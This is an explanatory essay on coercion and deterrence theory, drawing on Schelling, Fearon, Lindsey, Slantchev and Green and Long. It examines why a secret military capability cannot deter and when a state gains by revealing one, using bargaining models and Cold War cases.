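# Why coercion and deterrence require revealing the capability behind them

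## What do coercion and deterrence mean, and what makes a threat work?

In the study of international relations, coercion is the attempt to get an adversary to act, or refrain from acting, by threatening it with harm. It includes deterrence, a threat meant to stop an adversary from doing something it has not yet done, and compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. Biddle (2020), however, notes in *Coercion Theory*, a guide for military officers, that some writers use "coercion" for compellence alone. Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), the American economist who coined the word "compellence", used the wider sense, and his books of 1960 and 1966 still supply much of the field's vocabulary.

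A threat works only through what its target believes, so a secret weapon frightens no one, however destructive it is. Yet an adversary who learns of the weapon may find a way to counter it, build one too, or attack before it is ready. We need a few distinctions, most of them Schelling's, to work out how far a state can threaten with a capability it would rather hide, and how it might prove it has that capability without giving it away.

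### Brute force and the power to hurt

Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, begins by distinguishing between taking something and making someone hand it over. Brute force means taking or destroying a thing directly. An army that overruns a province does not need the consent of the government that loses it. The power to hurt is the ability to inflict pain, and the prospect of more pain may lead the victim to choose differently. A state that wants a province surrendered without a fight needs the other government to decide to give it up.

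The same violence can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. The German attack at Verdun in 1916 was brute force if it was meant to use up French infantry as a military obstacle, but coercion if it was meant to make the loss of so many sons and husbands so unbearable that France would welcome a way out. Two armies' strengths can cancel each other, but one side's suffering does little to reduce the other's, so two countries may be able to hurt each other terribly even when neither could conquer the other.

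Unlike brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, the power to hurt is most successful "when held in reserve", because only harm still to come can influence a choice. A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade. Schelling counts Denmark in the Second World War as a case of successful violence, even though the country was almost unharmed by European standards, because fear of the German army made the Danes submit. Coercion also requires that a bargain be possible. The victim must lose less by complying than by suffering the threatened harm, and the coercer must want compliance more than it wants the victim's pain.

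Violence is harder to keep in reserve when the victim does not know what the coercer can do, and states have often shown their power to hurt by using some of it. In Schelling's reading, for example, the political target of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was the survivors in Tokyo, who learned from that city's destruction what might happen to others.

### Deterrence and compellence

In Biddle's account, the Gulf War of 1990–91 included all three uses of force. After Iraq seized Kuwait, the United States sent troops to the region to deter an Iraqi move into Saudi Arabia. In January 1991 it began bombing Iraq, largely to compel Iraq to leave Kuwait. An invasion force was also ready to use brute force to drive the Iraqi army out, whether or not Baghdad agreed.

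In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. To deter, a state can lay a minefield or post a garrison and wait, leaving the adversary to make the move that starts the clash. To compel, it must move first, often by starting the punishment and continuing until the adversary gives way, so it needs a punishment that it can itself bear for that long. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, which a deterrent threat does not, because otherwise the adversary can put off complying forever. The deadline must still leave time to comply. "Stay where you are" is also a clearer demand than "go back," which doesn't specify how far.

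Complying with a compellent demand is also more conspicuous than complying with a deterrent one. The Soviet Union could always maintain that it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not pretend in October 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. The United States responded to those missiles with a naval blockade, which Schelling admires because it gave a compellent demand some of the advantages of a deterrent one. Once the American ships were in place, they could wait, and Moscow had to decide whether its freighters would sail into the blockade.

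Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five empirical studies found that compellence succeeded only about 35 percent of the time. The figure depends on how each researcher classified the cases. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because when no attack comes, nobody can be sure that one was planned. The view that compellence is harder than deterrence therefore rests more on Schelling's reasoning than on a count of successes and failures.

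Biddle separates deterrence by punishment, in which the adversary expects to suffer for attacking, from deterrence by denial, in which the adversary expects the attack to fail. Denial relies on the same tanks and air defences that a state would use to fight off an attack. But an attacker who doesn't know about these defences won't be deterred by them, even if they then defeat the attack.

### What a threat needs

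*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) uses the example of disciplining children. The child has to hear the threat through the noise, understand it, and believe that the parent will carry it out. Together, Schelling's two books give five conditions for a threat to work, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The state must have the capability, meaning that it is able to do the harm. Germany built the V-2 rocket to intimidate Britain rather than to damage Allied forces, and had no warhead terrible enough for the purpose.
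2. It must have the resolve, meaning that it is willing to carry out the threat and bear the costs. In the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica* a pirate captain holds a knife to the throat of a prisoner to learn where the money is. His mate laughs, because a dead man cannot tell him.
3. It must communicate the threat. A kidnapper who cannot reach the family collects no ransom, and Schelling suggests, half seriously, a law that would lock up a victim's friends and relatives at once so that no demand could get through.
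4. The target must believe in both the capability and the resolve. That belief is the threat's credibility. The United States warned against putting offensive weapons in Cuba before the crisis of 1962, and the Soviet Union put them there, apparently because it found some part of the warning unclear or did not believe it.
5. The target must have an assurance that the harm will not come if it complies. A man who expects a bullet whatever he does has no reason to drop his gun, and a government that expects an attack in any case has a reason to strike first.

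A threat works by making the target believe that the state behind it has the capability and resolve to carry it out. A bluff can create that belief without the capability or the resolve, until the target finds out. A state may also have both and still fail to deter if the target doubts it.

In 1950, as American-led United Nations forces advanced through North Korea toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, the Chinese government tried to warn Washington that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. China had the army to do so and, as it soon showed, the will. According to *The Art of Commitment*, the Americans either did not receive the warning, did not understand it or did not find it credible, and they then spread out their forces in a way they would have avoided if they had received and believed it.

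China then sent its troops into Korea in secret. Schelling thinks that an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop and settle for the ground it had gained. The hidden army achieved surprise and great tactical success, but it had "no prospect of deterrence" because the Americans could not be deterred by troops they did not know about. He allows that China may have been set on recovering all of North Korea, in which case revealing the troops would not have achieved its aim. If China wanted only to protect its border, he thinks the secrecy was probably a mistake.

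### Capability and resolve

Most of Schelling's work is about resolve. In *The Art of Commitment*, he remarks that military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities and leave aside its intentions, but deterrence is about intentions, and the hardest part is getting others to believe one's own. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some in France doubted that they would defend France.

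He borrows an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks past the London police without being stopped because he carries a charge in his jacket and keeps one hand on the trigger. The chemist explains that the charge protects him only because the police believe he would set it off.

Much of the chapter deals with ways to create that belief. An army can burn the bridge behind it so that it has to fight. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it nearly impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. *The Strategy of Conflict* models such moves as a player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of its own payoffs. Schelling's example has two players, Row and Column. Column chooses left or right, then Row sees that choice and picks top or bottom.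 Row's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Row makes no threat, Column plays left, because it knows Row will then choose top to get 2 points instead of 0. That gives Column 5. Row would like to threaten to play bottom if Column plays left, but Column would not believe the threat, because carrying it out would leave Row with 0 points instead of 2.

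Now suppose that before play begins, Row publicly binds itself to lose 5 points whenever it plays top. The top row is then worth −3 or −4 to Row, so Row will play bottom whatever Column does. Column gets 1 by playing left or 2 by playing right, so it plays right. Row gets 5 and never incurs the penalty.

The commitment works because Column can see in the table what payoffs it would get in the bottom row. Schelling first sets out games of this kind by assuming that all the payoffs are obvious to both players. That was a fair assumption for the nuclear standoff of the 1960s. The world took for granted, as he observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia. The doubt was whether it would do so over Berlin. When the capability itself is in doubt, a commitment to use it does not help much. A government that stakes its reputation on using a weapon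 shows that it would hate to back down, but it shows much less about whether the weapon exists or works.

### Private information, cheap talk and clandestine capability

The political scientist James Fearon put both kinds of doubt into one framework in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argues that because war costs both sides something, two rational governments ought to be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. One reason they may fail is that each side's leaders have private information about their own capabilities and willingness to fight. Neither side can simply take the other's word on these, because each can get a better deal by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, and both know this.

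A claim to possess a powerful weapon therefore proves little, since a government without one has good reason to make the same claim. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so a weak state can make it as easily as a strong one. Communicating a threat is thus partly a matter of communicating evidence. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so.

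Many weapons, such as guns, work just as well after an opponent has seen them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, make this point about new tanks and missiles, and contrast them with clandestine capabilities, which lose much or all of their effect when the adversary learns how they work. Their example is a reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea understood which weaknesses the technique exploited, it could repair them. Such a repair is a countermeasure, a step the adversary takes to weaken a capability it has learned of.

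The Doomsday Machine of their title comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but its ambassador reveals this only after a rogue American general has ordered the bombers in. Secrecy gained the Soviets nothing, since the machine would have worked just as well after an announcement. But the owner of a clandestine capability has a reason to keep it secret. If a country learns that a rival has a way to disable its missiles, it can fix the weakness, but until it learns this, it has no reason to be deterred.

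## Why can a secret capability not deter or compel?

The argument that a secret capability cannot coerce anyone is short enough to set out in full.

1. A threat succeeds only if its target decides to do what the threatening state wants.
2. The target decides by comparing what it expects to happen if it complies with what it expects if it refuses.
3. Those expectations depend on what it believes the other state can and will do.
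4. If a capability is wholly secret, the target believes exactly what it would believe if the capability did not exist.
5. Therefore the target decides exactly as it would if the capability did not exist, and the capability adds nothing to the threat.

The first premise is Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force. Rejecting the second or third would mean holding that governments react to things they have no inkling of. The fourth is true by definition, because "wholly secret" here means that the target has no idea the capability might exist. That definition makes the conclusion hard to dispute, but it also limits where it applies, since few governments are so ignorant about their rivals. If a secret weapon made its owner bolder, for example, the target might notice and wonder why, and the weapon would then no longer be wholly secret.

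Writers on deterrence often make the stronger claim that the owner has to communicate the threat. Lindley (2009), a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, writes, "No threats made, no fear created." This is true only if a target has no way to learn of a capability except from its owner, but governments also learn of capabilities from spies and leaks, or guess at them.

### The doomsday machine

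The best-known illustration of the argument, the doomsday machine, began as a thought experiment. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, invented it in 1960 to show what was wrong with the idea that any nuclear war had to be total and automatic. In a passage from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines spending $10 billion on a device buried underground and wired to sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, a computer would set off the device and destroy all human life.

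Kahn also describes a version meant to stop lesser offences. As part of the design, the United States would list everything the Soviets were forbidden to do and tell them that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. He thought nobody should build either version, because if deterrence failed the machine would kill too many people with no chance for a human to intervene.

In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets reveal their doomsday machine too late for it to deter an attack. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, quotes the Soviet ambassador's excuse that the machine was to be announced at the Party Congress on Monday and that the premier loves surprises.

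Princeton's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), a handout for a game theory course, explains that the Soviets make their threat credible but fail at the much easier job of telling people about it. Their doomsday machine is automatic, so nobody has to wonder whether Soviet leaders would really go through with something so insane. According to the guide, they should have announced the machine as soon as it worked and invited American officials to inspect it. The film's Americans make the same mistake by not telling Moscow about Plan R. The plan lets lower-ranking commanders order a nuclear attack if an enemy has killed the president, which ought to convince Moscow that a surprise attack on Washington would be pointless.

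The guide also points out that a country could announce a doomsday machine but build only the computers and the scenery. Until somebody exposed the fake, it would deter better than the real machine in the film.

The Soviet Union later built a system that loosely resembled Kahn's device. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described how it would launch missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. In a crisis, the general staff would send a message that allowed a radio station near Moscow to act without further orders. If the station's equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would send launch orders to rockets that would fly over the missile fields and transmit the command to fire. A small team had to carry out some mechanical steps, and the rest was automatic. The Princeton guide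 objects to the name "doomsday machine" because the system had several human and mechanical safeguards.

On 13 November 1984, the Soviets exercised this system by launching two missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked both, but the launches looked like an ordinary test. Blair learned what had happened only after the Cold War, from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Until Washington knew of the system, American planners had no reason to consider it when judging whether a strike on the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

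The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says the Soviets kept the system quiet because they were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans could disable it if they learned of it. The reason he finds more interesting is that they also built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who trust that their missiles will be launched in retaliation even if they die are under less pressure to launch immediately on a warning that may be false. Secrecy doesn't undermine this purpose, because only the system's owners have to believe in it.

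### What secrecy does to a bargain

In Fearon's 1995 bargaining model, two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. War costs each side *c* here, although Fearon lets the two costs differ. A therefore expects *p* − *c* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*.

Suppose neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake. Then A prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *c*, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than *p* + *c*. Both sides prefer any division between those limits to war. The range is 2*c* wide, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

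If A has a secret weapon, the least A will accept depends on its real chance of winning, but the most B will concede depends on B's estimate of that chance. In this example, *c* is 0.1 and the weapon raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8.

| | A's real chance of winning | B's estimate of it | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A gets 0.4 to 0.6 |
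| Secret weapon | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | War |
| Known weapon | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | A gets 0.7 to 0.9 |

With the weapon secret, B still concedes at most 0.6, the same as if A had no weapon. A expects 0.7 from fighting, so it fights. B goes to war expecting 0.4, when its real prospects are worth only 0.1. If B had known about the weapon, the two could have avoided war by agreeing on 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which gives each side 0.1 more than it can expect from fighting. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes adversaries in B's position as "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

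The last row of the table assumes that the weapon still works after B learns of it, but a clandestine capability stops working once B knows about it.

A smaller hidden advantage does not cause a war. If the weapon raised *p* only to 0.65, A would expect 0.55 from fighting and would settle for the 0.6 that B is willing to concede. If B had known about the weapon, it would have conceded up to 0.75. In general, a hidden advantage leads to war when it is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, here 0.2. When it is smaller, the states can still make a deal, but the weapon does not improve A's share.

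In Fearon's account, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan resembles the middle row. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates of victory added up to well over 1. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals exchanged during 1903, because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack.

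Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Japan therefore attacked, and it won. Contempt may have misled the Russians as much as Japanese concealment did. Fearon's model concerns rational governments and leaves out prejudice, but a rival that underestimates a state out of prejudice will also offer it too little.

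Hidden strength causes more trouble in this kind of bargaining than hidden willingness to bear the costs of war. If both sides know that *p* is 0.5 but B does not know how much A minds those costs, an even split still avoids war, because each side expects 0.5 minus some cost from fighting. When *p* itself is in doubt, there may be no split that is sure to avoid war. A will insist on at least 0.7 if it has the weapon, but B will concede no more than 0.6 if it does not believe A has it.

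*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) proves a general version of this. If states are uncertain about their relative strength and the costs of war are low, every bargaining procedure carries some risk of war as long as either side can reject the final terms and fight. This holds regardless of who makes the offers, in what order, or whether there is a mediator, so Fearon's result does not depend on the simple game he chose, in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. If only the costs are uncertain, some procedures avoid war altogether.

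### How much suspicion is enough?

B's estimate in the table does not have to be exactly right to prevent the war. Suppose B thinks there is a one-in-three chance that A has the weapon. B then estimates *p* at 0.6 and will concede 0.7, just enough to match what A expects from fighting. (This assumes that A would make the same demand without the weapon, so B learns nothing from the demand.) B can reach that estimate without an announcement, and may well be wrong about what the weapon is.

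Deterrence can require even less. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if it attacks and goes unpunished, and suffers a net loss of *L* if it is punished. It believes that punishment will follow with probability *q*. If it holds back, it gains and loses nothing. Attacking is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, which is negative when

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 10 percent. An attacker that sees a 5 percent chance of punishment expects to gain 5 and attacks. At 20 percent, it expects to lose 10 and does not attack. Any suspicion above 10 percent is enough to deter the attacker, even if it thinks it would probably go unpunished.

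The same formula supports the original argument, because if *q* is zero, attacking is worth *G* however large *L* is. The owner of a doomsday machine can raise *L* almost without limit, which reduces the suspicion needed for deterrence to a tiny fraction, but not to zero.

Schelling did not think that a threat had to be certain either. According to *The Art of Commitment*, the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the country did not seem worth the risk, given Soviet strength and the likelihood that the Soviet Union would react. The West knew that the Soviet army existed, but when the capability is also in doubt, *q* combines two judgements. If an attacker sees a 20 percent chance that its rival has a weapon, and a 50 percent chance that the rival would use it if it did, the attacker will put the chance of punishment at 10 percent.

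A state does not have to announce a capability for its rivals to fear it. Israel has relied for decades on others' belief in a nuclear arsenal that it does not acknowledge. Rivals can also learn of a capability through spies. In the 1960s the United States kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, but Green and Long report that the Soviets learned of it from a spy ring.

But the threshold is low only when the possible loss is far larger than anything the attacker could gain, as with nuclear weapons. If a capability could inflict a loss only about as large as the gain the attacker hopes for, so that *G* and *L* are both 10, the attacker will be deterred only if it thinks punishment is more likely than not, and a vague rumour will rarely convince it of that.

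Compellence also usually requires more. Suppose a state must either give up a province it values at 45 or risk a punishment that would do it 90 worth of harm. It will give up the province only if it thinks punishment is more than 50 percent likely. The coercing state must also tell the target what to give up, even if it keeps its weapon secret.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a hard test of how well suspicion deters in practice. Besides the longer-range missiles that caused the crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for short-range use: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft (National Security Archive, 2013). Their obvious use was against an American invasion, but American intelligence did not detect any of them.

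Reconnaissance photographs gave the United States a clue on 25 October. They showed a Luna launcher, which could fire either nuclear or conventional rockets, but American planners discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, proposed air strikes and an invasion. The same day, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

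On 2 November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Maxwell Taylor, told President Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. In his memorandum, included in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he wrote that the Cubans would be "foolhardy" to use such weapons because American forces would reply with overwhelming nuclear force. Taylor suspected the danger but did not rule out an invasion because of it.

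The warheads became public knowledge only in 1992, when a Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, was there and had to hold on to a table to steady himself, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

The Council's account says that Soviet commanders in Cuba needed no permission from Moscow to fire their nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive is more cautious. It says that the commanders certainly had the means, but that historians still dispute whether they had the authority, and that on 27 October Moscow expressly forbade them to use the weapons without its order. An invasion would have been extremely dangerous either way, and the planners who recommended it had badly underestimated the danger.

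Kennedy was looking for a diplomatic way out and did not know about the hidden warheads, so they do not explain his decision not to invade. Under the inequality above, the planners would have multiplied a small chance of nuclear attack by an enormous loss, but they seem to have treated the small chance as negligible. A state that relies on suspicion alone depends on its rival taking an unlikely disaster seriously.

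### What an unknown capability can still do

A secret capability can still win a war. In the bargaining example, A expects 0.7 from fighting, and B's ignorance may improve A's chances further by leaving B unprepared. A state may also use the capability to seize what it wants without making a demand.

According to East German intelligence sources cited by Green and Long, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans gave Moscow no hint of it, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. While it stayed secret, the programme could not make Soviet leaders more cautious, though it might have been very valuable in a war. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described the choice in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence,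 and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Using a hidden weapon also reveals at least part of the secret, so a state may start a war with a surprise attack and then coerce its enemy by threatening more attacks. Fearon suggests that some states fight partly to prove their strength. A rising state may look for a war to do this if it cannot persuade others by talking.

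## What does a state lose by revealing a capability, and when is it worth it?

If a state lost nothing by showing its strength, and its rival could check what it showed, it would be hard to explain why strong states keep secrets. Suppose a rival thinks a state's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. If no state discloses anything, the rival assumes the average, 0.65. A state with a chance of 0.8 therefore gains by showing its strength. The average among the silent states then drops to 0.6, so a state with a chance of 0.7 shows its strength too. That lowers the average to 0.55, and a state with a chance of 0.6 does the same. Only the weakest state stays silent, so the rival can infer its chance is 0.5.

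Economists call this unravelling. *False Modesty*, a paper about whether to disclose good news, credits the result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, among others. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misreport them, for example because the buyer can test the product. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that whatever he hides is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

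Military commanders have sometimes done the same. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) recounts how a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862. The Union commander, John Wilder, refused to take the Confederates' word for their numbers, so one of their commanders let him ride along the lines and count the artillery positions. Wilder then surrendered.

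The Confederates lost little by this, because Wilder could do nothing about the guns he had counted. A state can lose more by revealing a clandestine capability. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of slides about company managers and investors, says unravelling may stop because disclosure may be costly or because the manager may have no private information to disclose. Both reasons apply to secret weapons, since showing one may weaken it and a rival often doesn't know whether one exists.

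Suppose that any of the four states loses 0.12 by disclosing its capability, because the rival adjusts its defences. The strongest still discloses and ends up at 0.68. A state with a chance of 0.7 would end up at 0.58, so it stays silent and lets the rival treat it as the average of the remaining three, which is 0.6. The rival can therefore no longer assume that a silent state is the weakest. If the capability is clandestine, the strongest state may also lose the most by disclosing it, so even that state may stay silent.

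### How much can a state afford to lose?

In the earlier bargaining example, state A's secret weapon raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. State B doesn't know about the weapon and concedes at most 0.6, so A fights, with an expected payoff of 0.7. Now suppose that revealing the weapon lets B make it less effective, lowering A's chance of winning from *p* = 0.8 to *p′*.

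If A can make a final offer that B must either accept or fight over, A can get everything B would concede, which is *p′* + 0.1. Revealing therefore pays when *p′* + 0.1 is more than 0.7, that is, when *p′* is above 0.6. In general, a state that would otherwise fight gains by revealing when

*p′* > *p* − 2*c*,

where 2*c* is the two sides' combined cost of war.

| A's chance of winning after it reveals | Most B will concede | A's better choice |
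|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (B can do nothing) | 0.9 | Reveal |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | Reveal |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Either |
| 0.5 (B cancels the weapon) | 0.6 | Conceal and fight |

A can therefore give up as much as two-thirds of the weapon's advantage and still do no worse than if it had fought. This is true only because A collects all of the savings from avoiding war. If the two sides split those savings equally, A gets only *p′*, so it needs *p′* to be above 0.7.

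A state that would settle rather than fight has less reason to keep its weapon secret than one that expects it may have to fight. When the weapon raised A's chance of winning only to 0.65, A still accepted B's offer, so revealing it would improve A's share as long as any of the weapon's advantage survived. The same is true of a very powerful weapon if war is too costly to fight.

The calculation covers only one bargain. A may need the weapon again, against B or somebody else, and B may not keep to the deal. Lindsey notes that an opponent might give in for the moment and then mobilise more forces to demand a revision. If B needs a year to build a countermeasure, A has leverage for that year and should use it to get something that B can't easily take back.

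### Why both strong and weak states keep secrets

Japan had a low *p′* in 1904 because explaining its plan to the Russians would have helped them defeat it. But Fearon, who used this case, acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal their capabilities. Two later models supply part of that theory.

Lindsey's model has an attacker, a defender and two possible plans of attack. Both sides know how good the first plan is. Only the attacker knows how good the second is, since it may depend on a secret technology. The attacker does worse if the defender has prepared for the plan it uses. The attacker can prove how good the second plan is at no cost, and if it does, the two sides make peace and split equally what they save by not fighting.

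The table shows one case, in which each side loses 0.05 by fighting and the defender prepares for the known plan two-thirds of the time. The attacker always uses whichever plan gives it the better odds.

| Attacker's secret plan | Chance of winning if the defender has prepared for the plan used | Chance if it has not | Share from revealing | Expected result of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the known plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
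| As good as the known plan | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Worse than the known plan | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The strong attacker prefers to fight, even though it could prove its strength without using any resources. If it revealed its plan, the defender would know exactly what to prepare for, and the attacker would get a worse bargain. The middle attacker reveals its capability because it has two equally good plans, and even a fully informed defender must guess between them. The weak attacker gains as much from fighting as from revealing, so it sometimes fights, hoping that the defender has prepared for a secret plan that the attacker doesn't have.

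The defender therefore can't infer from an attacker's willingness to fight that it is strong. Overestimating an enemy can also lead to war, by drawing defences away from where the attack will come. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic plan for attacking Greece, but they tricked Germany into believing they had a large army ready to invade it. German forces moved away from Sicily, the real target.

The atomic bomb is Lindsey's example of a strong secret option. American officials considered demonstrating it to Japan before using it. They decided against this partly because Japan might have moved American prisoners near the likely targets or concentrated its fighters on intercepting the bombers. They expected the bomb to work better than an invasion even if Japan knew about it, but thought it would work best as a surprise.

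War is most likely in Lindsey's model when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise is worth little, the attacker reveals its capability and settles, and if it is worth a great deal, the defender offers generous terms to avoid the risk. But the Sicily and atomic bomb examples both come from a war already under way, when the Allies gave up little chance of a negotiated peace by keeping their secrets. They are better evidence that surprise is worth protecting than that secrecy starts wars.

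*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) examines a state that must decide how much to demand before its opponent decides whether to mobilise. Suppose a strong state would win 80 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 50 percent against a mobilised one, while a weak state would win 40 and 30 percent of the time. Mobilising then improves the opponent's chances by 30 percentage points against a strong state but only 10 against a weak one. If the opponent needs an expected improvement of more than 20 points to justify mobilising, it will mobilise only if it thinks the state is more likely to be strong than weak.

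A strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one, because a large demand would reveal its strength. It may have to settle for less, but if the opponent refuses, the opponent enters the war unprepared. The more a strong state would gain from surprise, the less often it feigns weakness. An opponent with that much to lose mobilises on slight suspicion, so only a very small demand would avoid alarming it.

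Slantchev uses the model to explain why China hid its army in Korea in 1950, a choice Schelling thought was probably a mistake. Chinese troops marched over mountain roads and camouflaged themselves by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved while an aircraft was overhead. In late November the American command estimated the Chinese force at no more than about 70,000, but more than 300,000 had entered Korea. If China had shown these troops, American aircraft could have attacked them on the march, and Washington could have put more effort into the war.

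That makes the secrecy reasonable if Chinese leaders thought the Americans would probably keep advancing whatever China showed them. If a visible army would have stopped the advance, Schelling's criticism still holds. Lindsey points out that a strong state in Slantchev's model would prove its strength if it could do so without losing anything, because it would then get a better deal than it could by feigning weakness. Slantchev's argument therefore applies only when a state can't prove its strength or would lose something by doing so, while Lindsey's doesn't depend on that condition.

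### Countermeasures and replacements

These models describe a state that may be at war within weeks. But in peacetime, a war in which surprise would matter may be years away or may never come, and a government has time to replace any advantage it loses by revealing a capability. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that earlier scholars, who mostly saw little reason to signal a clandestine capability, paid too little attention to long peacetime competition. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that the audience includes allies and possible allies, who tend to side with whoever looks likely to win.

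The two factors in Green and Long's theory are how well the adversary could respond with countermeasures and how replaceable the capability is, meaning whether its owner could achieve the same effect another way. In the arithmetic above, the adversary's response determines how far *p′* falls, and replaceability determines whether the owner can raise it again.

| | Adversary could counter it easily | Adversary would struggle to counter it |
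|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | Conceal | Depends on the political gain |
| Easy to replace | Depends on the political gain | Reveal |

CANOPY WING, the reported American programme against Soviet command and control, belongs in the top left because the Soviets could apparently have countered it easily. Green and Long think Moscow may have done so for its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s, even without an American announcement. Their account of the programme comes from East German intelligence, so it is weak evidence of what American officials were thinking.

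The best example for the bottom right is from 1983, when Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The Soviets learned from this that the Americans could listen to low-level voice communications, but the United States had other ways to gather intelligence. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and Green and Long think their powerful, slow-moving air defence forces would probably have resisted an overhaul. The case supports the theory's account of when a state loses little by revealing a capability. The American aim was to embarrass Moscow, so the case doesn't show that disclosure deters.

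Anti-submarine warfare, the main case study in *Conceal or Reveal?*, shows how a state can lose a capability once its rival learns of it. After the spy ring told the Soviets how well the United States could track their missile submarines, they developed countermeasures, as American officials had feared. The Americans needed years to recover even some of that ability.

Whether revealing a capability is worth the loss can change with technology. In Holmes's summary of the case, early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that submarines had to approach the American coast. Longer-range missiles later let them stay in protected waters near home, and improving Western tracking gave them another reason to stay there. Both governments had to keep reconsidering what to reveal.

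Secrecy also has drawbacks for the owner. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly in war if its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players know only that secret capabilities, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and are supposed to work.

A rival or another country may also copy what it sees. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk that a technology will spread to other states. Copying can hurt the owner even when no countermeasure exists. If B builds the same weapon as A, A's chance of winning may fall from 0.8 back to 0.5, even though A's weapon works as well as before.

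Green and Long's theory can treat copying by the adversary as another kind of response, so the objection doesn't overturn it. But a government that asks only how quickly its main rival could build a countermeasure will underestimate what it loses by revealing a technology that many countries could use. The danger is greatest when a competitor needs little more than the knowledge that something is possible. It is smaller when the hard part is manufacturing the weapon or training people to operate it.

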